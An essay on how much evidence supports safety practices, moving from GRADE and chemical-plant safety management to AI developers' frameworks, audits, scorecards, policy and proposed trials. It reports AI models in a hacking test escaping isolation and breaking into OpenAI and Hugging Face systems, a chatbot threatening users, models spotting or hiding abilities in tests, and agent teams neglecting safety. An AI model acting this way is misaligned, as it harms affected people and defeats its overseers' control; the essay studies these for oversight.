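| Two options certainly work about equally well, and one may be more harmful or costly | Against the possibly worse option | Certain newer blood thinners during pregnancy |
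| Weak evidence suggests a possible catastrophe, and the benefit is modest | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

Guideline panels often ignore these limits. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examined American guidelines on heart disease and cancer and found 354 strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence. Only 66 of them (19 percent) fit one of GRADE's five exceptions. Unjustified strong recommendations were more common when panels relied on expert consensus. Of the 207 strong recommendations these panels made on weak evidence, 189 favored an intervention, although three of the five exceptions are for recommendations against one.

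A recommendation can break GRADE's rule and still be right. For example, Yao and colleagues classify as unjustified a recommendation that doctors estimate a patient's individual risks before heart valve surgery and discuss them with the patient, but few people would want doctors to wait for a trial before doing this. Guyatt, who helped develop GRADE, co-wrote the study, so it measures how well panels follow his own group's rule.

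The exceptions can also be interpreted broadly. Chong and colleagues examined Irish national guidelines and found that about seven in ten of the strong recommendations based on low or very low certainty evidence fit one of the five situations, most often the one about danger to life. But none of the guidelines had cited an exception. The researchers matched the recommendations to the situations afterwards, which is easier than using the situations to limit what can be recommended in the first place.

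### Applying the exceptions to an SMS requirement

Suppose a regulator wants to require every chemical plant to have a safety management system (SMS). The evidence that this would prevent explosions has very low certainty, so a strong recommendation would need one of the exceptions.

The exception for danger to life fits a patient with avian influenza, who is already ill, faces a high risk of death and has no good alternative. An explosion at a plant can kill dozens of people, but if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, the danger is less immediate, and the regulator has alternatives such as sending inspectors or requiring better relief valves. If the possibility of a disaster were enough, every proposal for preventing disasters would qualify, including proposals that contradict each other. The exception fits better when a particular plant has had a run of large leaks and nobody has found the cause.

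The exception for equally effective options could help in designing the requirement. If weak evidence suggested that a list of 15 components prevents as many accidents as a list of 29, and the shorter list was clearly cheaper, GRADE would still allow a strong recommendation for the shorter one. Nobody seems to have compared the two lists this way.

Regulators might be tempted to withdraw inspectors from plants that have a certified SMS. The possibility of a catastrophe could justify a strong recommendation against this version of the policy. If the paperwork looks good while the equipment decays, as at the Esso gas plant, there could be an explosion that an inspector would have prevented, and the harm would be much greater than the savings on inspections.

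The basic requirement therefore gets a conditional recommendation. A doctor can discuss a conditional recommendation with each patient, but a regulator who makes one mandatory for everyone is treating it as a strong one. It would be more consistent to begin with the most dangerous plants, or to set a date on which the requirement expires unless the evidence has improved.

### Parachutes

People who want to adopt a practice without a trial often compare it to a parachute, as Thomas did in his review of safety management systems. A satirical article by Gordon Smith and Jill Pell in the *BMJ* in 2003 made the comparison famous. They searched for randomized trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for such a trial.

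In 2018 Robert Yeh and colleagues published such a trial in the same journal. They randomly assigned 23 people to jump from an aircraft with either a parachute or an empty backpack. The aircraft were parked on the ground, and the average jump was about 0.6 meters. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury.

People who believe that a treatment will save them refuse to have it assigned at random, so a trial may recruit only those who hardly need it. The same could happen in a trial of a safety management system (SMS) if only careful companies volunteered.

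The 2003 parachute article is a good reply to anyone who accepts only randomized trials as evidence. It gives much less support for adopting a particular practice on weak evidence, because hardly any practice works as well or as quickly as a parachute. Suppose that 1 percent of people who fall from an aircraft would survive without a parachute and nearly 100 percent survive with one. A single safe landing is then about 100 times as likely if parachutes work as if they do nothing.

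Compare a plant with a yearly explosion risk of 1 in 1,000, and an SMS that would halve it. A year without an explosion has a probability of 99.95 percent if the system works and 99.9 percent if it doesn't, so the observation favors the system by a factor of only 1.0005. The plant would need about 9,200 such years to provide as much evidence as one parachute jump:

1.0005ⁿ = 100, so n ≈ 9,200

Most organizational practices, like the SMS, work through many people who may or may not do their part, and they reduce a risk that was already small. Removing potassium chloride from a ward or installing a machine guard that workers can't remove is closer to a parachute, because each blocks one route to a death no matter how anyone behaves.

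Doctors have also overused the parachute comparison. In 2018 Michael Hayes and colleagues collected 35 medical practices that authors had compared to parachutes. Researchers had run or started randomized trials of 22 of them, and only six of those 22 had a clear benefit.

### What experts can add, and how to check them

When the studies are poor, someone still has to estimate how likely a practice is to work. Experts know things no study has recorded, such as which alarms operators ignore and which steps a tired crew will skip, and they can foresee side effects. But Yao and colleagues' results suggest that a panel asked only to agree on a recommendation will tend to favor doing something.

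Experts give more useful answers to narrow questions. A regulator could break the question of whether an SMS works into three: what percentage of serious faults workers would report, what percentage of the reported faults managers would repair within a month, and what percentage of explosions begin with a fault of that kind. If the answers are 50, 40 and 30 percent, the system would prevent about 6 percent of explosions in this way (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3). An expert who had guessed at a 50 percent reduction would have to explain how the system would prevent the other 44 percent.

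How experts are asked for their estimates also matters. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts write down their estimates separately, then see the others' estimates and reasons without names and revise their own. This makes it harder for the most senior expert to decide the result. The method doesn't help if all the experts have read the same misleading studies or work for companies that sell certification.

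The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to check experts before relying on them. An analyst mixes the questions of interest with others to which the analyst knows the answers but the experts don't. Each expert gives a range for every answer, and the analyst gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges and is 90 percent sure of each, but only four contain the right answer. If her confidence were justified, a result that bad would occur about one time in 7,000, so the analyst should give her little weight.

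For an SMS, the test questions could be about the share of barrier tests that will fail next year or the number of leaks at a group of plants. Someone who predicts leaks well may still be wrong about explosions, which involve rarer combinations of failures. Even so, an expert's record of tested predictions is a better reason to trust them than their job title.

### A threshold for adoption

Shojania and colleagues describe the choice in their letter as one between two risks: adopting a practice that is useless or harmful, and missing one that works. A simple formula shows how to weigh them. Let p be the probability that the practice works, B its benefit if it does, and C its cost, which the organization pays either way. Adopting the practice is worthwhile on average if

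p × B > C

Suppose that a regulator is responsible for 200 plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year. A disaster would cost $500 million, including a value for the lives lost. An SMS would cost each plant $100,000 a year, or $20 million in total, and if it works it would halve the risk. Without it, the regulator expects 0.2 disasters a year, so a working system would prevent 0.1 a year, worth $50 million. The threshold is

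p > C / B = 20 / 50 = 40 percent

A regulator should require the system if it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the system works, even though the evidence is weak, but not if it thinks the chance is 25 percent. If the system cost only $20,000 per plant, the minimum chance that would justify requiring it would fall to 8 percent. This effect of cost is why Leape and Shojania could agree about potassium chloride but disagree about expensive computers.

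The same threshold follows from comparing the two errors. Adopting a useless system wastes $20 million a year. Rejecting one that works loses $30 million, which is the benefit minus the cost. Someone who refuses to act until she is 95 percent sure is behaving as if the first error were 19 times as bad as the second (0.95 / 0.05), whereas here it is only two-thirds as bad. Demanding a trial first is therefore a judgment about costs as well as about science, a point that also matters in disputes over AI policy. (A statistically significant trial doesn't mean that a practice has a 95 percent chance of working, but people who insist on one are usually asking for a high degree of confidence.)

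The formula leaves out the possibility that the practice does harm. If there is a 10 percent chance that the new paperwork distracts managers enough to raise the risk of disaster by a quarter, the expected harm is $2.5 million a year, and the threshold rises from 40 to 45 percent. The result also depends heavily on B. If the system would prevent 6 percent of disasters instead of half, B falls to $6 million, and the requirement isn't worth $20 million even if it is certain to work. Enthusiasts can get the answer they want by choosing a large B, so they should have to justify B as carefully as p.

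The regulator could also test the system before making a permanent decision, by requiring it at 100 plants chosen by lottery and comparing them with the other 100 for three years. With p at 50 percent, adopting the system everywhere is worth $5 million a year on average (25 − 20), so requiring it at only half the plants would give up $2.5 million a year, or $7.5 million in total. If the regulator then knew whether the system worked, it could adopt it only in that case, which would be worth $15 million a year on average (half of 30). That is $10 million a year more than adopting it everywhere without knowing, and the gain would make up for the $7.5 million in nine months.

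The 200 plants would probably not have a single disaster in those three years, so the trial would have to count failed barrier tests instead. The results would not fully settle the question, and they would be worth less than $10 million a year. But the lottery would be better than a mandate that nobody evaluates. It would also be easier to reverse, because half the plants would not yet have hired staff and bought software for a system that might be useless.

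## How AI developers' safety practices would be graded

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have also adopted safety practices before anyone has tested them. These companies, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, want to prevent harms such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or operating outside anyone's control. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review how developers manage such risks, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They conclude that evidence of the practices' real-world effectiveness remains limited, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring.

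The evidence for AI developers' safety practices may not merit even a rating of "limited". Thomas had 37 studies of safety management systems to grade, but no published study appears to compare the harm caused by AI developers that use a given practice with the harm caused by those that don't, or even to measure harm at one developer before and after it adopted the practice.

### Five practices and their rungs

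Developers' main organizational practices are safety frameworks, release reviews, safety cases, incident reporting and outside audits. A frontier safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and managing severe risks from its most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The last column of the table gives a comparable practice elsewhere and the NHMRC level of the studies on it.

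| Practice | Direct evidence of effect at AI developers | Comparable practice that researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A few cases of companies adding safeguards when a model neared or reached a threshold | Certified safety management (III-2) |
| Release review | Company descriptions of the process | Surgical checklist (II to IV) |
| Safety case | None | None, despite decades of use |
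| Incident reporting | Accounts of single incidents | None on its own |
| Outside audit | None | Government safety inspections (II) |

The evidence that these practices prevent harm ranks the same for all five. It falls outside the NHMRC hierarchy, since even level IV requires someone to measure outcomes among those who received the intervention. On the Oxford scale it belongs at level 5, with expert opinion and reasoning from first principles.

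Frameworks have the most direct evidence, but it concerns what companies do. Most frameworks contain if-then commitments, which say that the developer will add certain safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain capability. In 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later case. The company concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. These are case reports of frameworks apparently working as intended. They don't show whether the companies would have added the safeguards anyway or whether the safeguards stopped any attacks.

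In a release review, managers or a committee decide whether a model is safe enough to use. At the chip company NVIDIA, an independent committee must approve models in the riskiest of five tiers, while a business unit leader can approve those one tier below. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. To estimate the effect of reviews, researchers would need to know how often reviews delayed or changed a release, and what happened afterwards. Reviewers also depend on tests that have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

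The argument for safety cases rests on their use in other industries, beginning with British nuclear power in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the AI versions differ too much from the originals to share their reputation. An aerospace engineer argues that an engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. In AI safety cases, developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers could not find anything dangerous. The critics also warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely rubber-stamps a decision. They are defending their own field's methods, though, and the history of the SMS shows that using a method for a long time is not the same as measuring its effect.

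AI developers have hardly begun to use full safety cases, so there is little to grade yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Incident reports mainly show where other controls failed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives the company's account of an incident in July 2026. During internal tests of hacking ability, with safeguards deliberately reduced, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had told them to attack. Like the explosion at Texas City, this shows that controls can fail but not how often. It also doesn't show whether publishing such an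 account makes the next failure less likely. The other practices still need incident reporting, because nobody can tell whether reviews or audits prevent incidents without counting the incidents.

Outside audits are at an early stage. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

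The best evidence that outside scrutiny improves safety comes from the federal lottery for workplace inspections. GRADE raters who applied this evidence to AI audits would start with a rating of high. They would take off one level for imprecision, because the margin of error is wide, and two for indirectness, because AI auditors cannot impose fines and workplace injuries differ from harms such as model theft. The final rating would be very low. Release reviews and safety cases could not be rated at all, because GRADE applies to estimated effects and nobody has estimated the effects of these practices.

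*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) calls model-focused auditing and documentation "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". "Unvalidated" is fair on this evidence. Calling the practices "rituals" would require evidence that they do nothing, which is as scarce as evidence that they work.

### What the scorecards measure

Two organizations publish scores for developers' safety practices, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the practices work. One is SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, such as whether the company defines how much risk it will accept. Each score could range from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent. The criteria were divided into four equally weighted groups: identifying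 risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

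| Company | Framework score, 2025 | Index grade, summer 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) |
| G42 | 24% | – |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – |
| Magic | 11% | – |
| Naver | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – |
| Z.ai | – | D- (0.88) |
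| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) |

The median framework score was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent, so developers could promise much more by copying commitments that other companies have already made.

Neither scorecard measures how much harm is prevented. Stelling and colleagues say they check whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would reach it in time. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The researchers suggest that raising the median score to 54 percent could make AI substantially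 safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". A study of effectiveness would have to test that assumption.

The totals also depend on weights that no accident data support, and nobody knows whether identifying risks or treating them prevents more harm. xAI scored 22 percent for identifying risks and 5 percent for treating them, while Microsoft scored 7 and 28 percent. Microsoft has a slightly higher total because the groups count equally. xAI would be well ahead if identifying risks had the most weight and far behind if treating them did.

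The Index includes some evidence closer to outcomes, such as serious incidents and how models perform on safety tests, but the Future of Life Institute describes its coverage of real-world harm as incomplete. Other indicators don't measure safety outcomes, though a company could reasonably be marked down on them. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be made safe.

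Agreement between the two scorecards is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be. The Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts do the grading. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that SaferAI then ranked third.

Researchers could in principle validate a scorecard by checking whether low-scoring companies later have more accidents. The first case doesn't fit that pattern, since OpenAI came second on both scorecards and had the Hugging Face incident the month after the Index stopped collecting evidence. This is weak evidence against the scores, because OpenAI builds some of the most capable models and therefore has more opportunities for such an incident than Cohere does. Such confounding would make most comparisons among a dozen companies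 unreliable. Even if the first catastrophe happened at a company in the bottom half of the table, that would barely support the scores, because chance alone would produce the same result half the time.

Scorecards are more useful for tracking developers' promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger limits. Outsiders can confirm such changes from documents, without waiting for an accident.

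### Twelve developers for ten years

Researchers who followed the 12 companies with published frameworks for ten years would have 120 organization-years of data. By the formula for rare events, a trial of a practice that halves a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 needs about 94,000 organization-years, nearly 800 times as many.

The formula can also be used to calculate how often an event must occur for 120 organization-years to be enough to study it. With 60 organization-years in each arm, the companies without the practice would need about 47 events in total, or roughly four every five years at each company. Embarrassing failures might happen that often, but catastrophes are unlikely to.

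A perfect record would not be very reassuring either. By the rule of three, 120 years without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a yearly risk of 2.5 percent per company. At that level, the chance that at least one of the 12 has a catastrophe in a given year is

1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 26 percent

Even these figures are too optimistic, because a company's years are not independent. It keeps many of the same managers and habits from one year to the next. If the correlation between its years were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the 120 organization-years would provide about as much information as 43 independent ones. The companies also influence one another. Sixteen developers pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, so many of them adopted the practice at around the same time, which leaves few similar companies for comparison. By the tenth year,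 the AI models would also have little in common with those of the first.

Researchers can get more data by counting smaller events or by studying teams and tasks inside a company. Such experiments are more promising than any comparison of whole developers.

### Bringing in a safety management system from aviation

If developers can't generate their own evidence quickly, they could borrow a practice from an industry with a good safety record. For example, an AI developer could adopt an airline's safety management system (SMS), with hazard reporting, audits and a manager responsible for safety. But even in aviation, the evidence that an SMS prevents crashes has very low certainty. If it does work there, it probably depends on at least four support factors: inspectors, shared incident data, stable technology and known paths to an accident.

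Bengio and colleagues found little outside assessment of whether AI developers follow their safety frameworks, and no standardized external audits. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute evaluate models, but this is closer to testing a product than to inspecting the company that makes it. Governments could also inspect developers if they chose to pay for it.

Several public platforms collect reports of AI incidents, but developers, the companies that use their models and the firms that run the computers share little information with one another. One developer's SMS would therefore draw mostly on that developer's own mistakes. Reports like OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident would help if companies shared them routinely and included embarrassing details.

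AI developers lack the stable technology that airlines have, and no regulator can easily provide it. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a hazard it identifies this year will probably still matter next year. AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer could adapt the safety management system (SMS) by repeating its hazard analysis after every major change instead of once a year, but this would cost more and make the practice less like the one airlines use.

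The fourth factor is more controversial. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved by learning from accidents. Some AI harms might be irreversible, and some might arrive before developers have suitable safeguards. Barrier tests work well as a surrogate in a refinery because a relief valve behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected. An AI model might hide its abilities from testers, which would undermine these tests.

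Kroll and colleagues think the novelty of AI is exaggerated. They examine disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and find that people knew about the hazards but did not act on them. They trace the failures to constant rush, hostility to bad news, weak internal controls and rewards for speed, all of which they also see in the technology industry. If they are right, much of a safety management system (SMS) would affect safety at an AI developer, whatever the technology.

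Their evidence has a common weakness because they start from disasters and look for causes, without checking how many equally rushed organizations never had one. The Hugging Face incident partly supports both views. Any refinery manager would recognize the decision to run a dangerous test with safeguards reduced, but chemicals don't search for a way out of containment, as an AI model can.

One of their examples also shows the risk of borrowing. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX 8. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. This happened even though all four support factors were present in aviation.

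A developer would do better to adopt only some parts of a safety management system (SMS). Naming a person who can stop a release and protecting employees who report problems both depend on how people behave in organizations, which AI has not changed very much. Many developers have yet to describe these parts. In the 2025 assessment, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0 percent, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0 percent for internal audit. Developers have much less data for the parts of an SMS that rely on past accident rates.

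### How much evidence should AI policy require?

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI, and wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. That year Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers argued that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit heavily. They have since cited GRADE as an example of how health policymakers decide which evidence is credible, and observed that work on anything similar has barely begun in AI policy.

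Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting a high bar for evidence makes inaction easier to defend. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades demanding more proof while their products continued to cause harm. In AI, the companies that would face regulation also hold much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Evidence from experience is also weakest for disasters that have not happened yet. Challenger had made nine successful flights before the one that killed its crew. Nine successes are compatible with a failure risk of up to 28 percent per flight, even though they can feel like proof of safety.

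"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. The paper argues that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces the missing evidence. It lists 15 such process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection. Without such rules, companies have a motive not to look for dangers, because lawyers advise them that a written warning may be used against them in court.

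This is a good argument for rules that take little effort to follow. In the adoption threshold, a low C means that a measure is worth trying even if it probably won't work. The argument is less convincing when it treats the effort as negligible. Registering a model takes little work, but a thorough risk assessment occupies people who could be fixing problems, and Esso's experience suggests that a management system can draw attention away from the plant. The comparison with tobacco also has limits, because some companies demanded evidence in bad faith but that doesn't make every such demand dishonest. Casper and colleagues note that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose, which is a reason to examine the researchers' argument closely but doesn't answer it.

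GRADE's users may make a conditional recommendation even when the evidence is very weak. A policymaker who refused to act until a practice had high-certainty evidence would therefore be departing from GRADE.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing evidence that a risk exists with evidence that a practice reduces it. Newsom and the 17 researchers were asking mainly for the first kind, while medicine's hierarchy for treatments ranks the second. The Texas City explosion proved that refineries can explode, but not that an SMS prevents explosions. Both kinds matter to a decision. If a practice has only a 40 percent chance of reducing a risk, even conclusive proof that the risk is real cannot raise the practice's chance of helping above 40 percent.

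Newsom also commissioned a study of how California should govern advanced AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note that medicine often prioritizes randomized trials, but they don't do the same because the science of AI is too immature. They also accept historical comparisons, modeling, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail as evidence. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm.

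That is persuasive evidence that a risk exists, but it doesn't show whether a rule would reduce the risk. Physics can establish what a bomb would do, for example, but not whether an inspection program would stop somebody from building one. On whether rules work, Bommasani and colleagues rely largely on case studies, including tobacco, energy, pesticides, building codes and seat belts. These are useful for generating ideas, but they don't show how many industries adopted similar rules without becoming safer. In a medical evidence hierarchy, they would rank close to expert opinion.

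The two camps recommend many of the same things. The California report favors disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events, all of which appear in some form among the 15 measures. The camps still disagree about whether governments should also impose expensive restrictions before the evidence is available. The answer depends on how bad the harm could be and whether it would be reversible, and a ranking of study designs can't determine either.

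### What the law now requires

Lawmakers have acted while the dispute continues. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the United States had fully adopted only one of their 15 measures at the national level, a government institute for AI safety. States have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, a narrower successor to the vetoed bill, sets requirements for reporting incidents and requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which must also cover models that they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The Future of Life Institute lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among state laws that are in force or due to take effect.

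The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in 2025 gives them a way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. For the most advanced models, the code covers evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, information security, and reports of serious incidents. Signatories that develop these models must also give the EU's AI Office their frameworks.

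California, at least, now legally requires large frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, although the evidence for these practices is still expert opinion. Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to tell how the new requirements will affect risk. In GRADE's terms, lawmakers have turned a conditional recommendation into a mandate, but the requirements are mostly process rules, and the case for acting on weak evidence is strongest for rules of that kind.

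The rules could also do harm, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make vague ones. Stelling and colleagues already found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. They could score later versions of these promises by the same method to see whether the language becomes weaker. But weaker language would not show that the law was the cause, because competition between developers could have the same effect.

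Incident counts will at first be as hard to interpret as injury counts were after OSHA fined companies for poor record-keeping. If AI developers report many more incidents after the new laws take effect, the increase may reflect better reporting, as the laws intend, and the earlier figures will be a poor baseline.

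## Experiments AI developers could run on their own safety practices

A dozen companies are too few for a trial of a safety practice, but each company has many teams, and most safety practices operate within a team or a project. A developer could randomly assign a practice to some of its teams, projects, releases that go to a review committee, or groups of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system). Because the comparison would be within one company, differences between companies could not distort it.

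### A lottery among 40 teams

Suppose a developer has 40 teams, and each takes ten projects, such as training runs or new tools for agents, through a safety review in six months. Currently, a manager reads and signs the team's own account of the risks. Under a new procedure, two people from outside the team try to break the safeguards before anyone signs. The developer randomly assigns 20 teams to the new procedure, and the other 20 keep the current one.

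Projects in the same team share a manager and a set of habits. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the 400 projects count as about 276. Suppose also that reviews now miss a serious defect in 30 percent of projects and that the new procedure would halve this. The number of independent projects needed in each group, for the usual 5 percent threshold and 80 percent power, is

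n = 2.8² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.15² ≈ 118

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of projects with a missed defect under the old and new procedures. The trial needs about 236 projects in total, so 276 is enough, but only just. If the correlation were 0.10, the 400 projects would count as about 211, which is too few. A smaller improvement, from 30 to 20 percent, would take about 580 independent projects, or 84 teams.

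Randomizing individual projects would avoid the drop in effective sample size from 400 to 276. But a team that has watched outsiders break its safeguards will probably check the same weak points in its next project, even if that project is assigned to the old procedure. If the new methods spread to more than about a sixth of the old-procedure projects, the comparison would lose more information than it does through clustering.

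### What to count, and who should count it

The company needs a separate group of judges to examine every project after it passes review. It can't judge the new procedure by how many defects the reviewers using it report, because they have more time and more reason to report them. Before the lottery, the company should write down what counts as a serious defect, such as a supposedly closed test environment from which an agent can reach the internet, or a monitor that does not cover one of the agent's tools.

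The judges should spend the same number of hours on each project and should not know which procedure it went through. Somebody has to remove the team's name and the review paperwork before the judges see the project. At the end, the company can ask the judges to guess the procedure. If they are right much more than half the time, they were not fully blinded.

Judges also miss some defects. If they find only two-thirds of the defects in each group, they will record rates of 20 and 10 percent, and the trial will need about 390 independent projects instead of 236. The company could reduce this problem by planting known faults in some projects and removing them afterwards, although planted faults test only for dangers that someone has already thought of.

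A committee that rejected every project would never miss a defect, so the company should also record delays and how many harmless projects reviewers stopped. Missed defects are a surrogate outcome much closer to accidents than completed forms are, but the trial would still not show how many accidents the procedure prevents.

Staff who move between teams can spread the new procedure to projects assigned to the old one, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. If this happens in a fifth of those projects, their rate of missed defects falls from 30 to 27 percent, the difference shrinks from 15 points to 12, and the trial needs about 350 independent projects. The company could postpone transfers for six months, or randomly assign teams that often exchange staff as a single unit. The analysis should keep each project in the group it was first assigned to, because the staff who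 choose to transfer may be unusually careful.

### Borrowing the rules for trials of AI use

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign access to an AI system. A trial of a review procedure tests something different but can go wrong in many of the same ways. The guidelines recommend choosing a unit of randomization that contains spillover, checking whether participants follow their assignment, and keeping the model version fixed. A developer could hardly stop updating its models for six months. If both groups switch on the same day, the comparison remains fair, but the result becomes an average over two models.

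The guidelines also recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for novel claims, instead of the usual 0.05, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. This raises the multiplier in the formula from 2.8 to about 3.65 and the number of independent projects required from 236 to about 400, or 58 teams. With 40 teams, an experiment on a procedure that really halved missed defects would meet the stricter threshold only about 60 percent of the time.

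That standard is sensible for announcing that a procedure works, but too strict for deciding whether to keep using one, since a procedure that takes little time or money can be worth keeping even if it is probably useless. Nobody has piloted the guidelines or shown that following them improves research.

### Nine copies of one model

AI developers can compare many ways of organizing work because a team of AI agents can do the same project 30 times from an identical starting point. A human team needs months to get through ten projects.

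*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating even 27 of the 100 test patients brings the average to about $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide what to give up.

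The teams sacrificed more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, which means it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points), and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

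The researchers then tried different arrangements, running each about 30 times per model. Several resembled the release reviews that developers use. A programmer could not finish a piece of work until a reviewer approved it, and the reviewer was a dedicated agent, a fellow programmer or the manager. None of these versions reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat did not reliably close it either, although it helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models.

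In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and one programmer, the safety lead, took responsibility for it, with permission to change anybody's files. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 points compared with an ordinary team. The safety lead alone added 26 points and the document alone added 15. The combination still left a gap of 8 points on the news task with Opus 4.6.

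Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4.

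The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers used another AI model to find these behaviors in the transcripts. It was not blinded, because they told it how each run had turned out before it began its search, although they instructed it to rely only on quotations. They also did not assign the behaviors at random, and on the news task the behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

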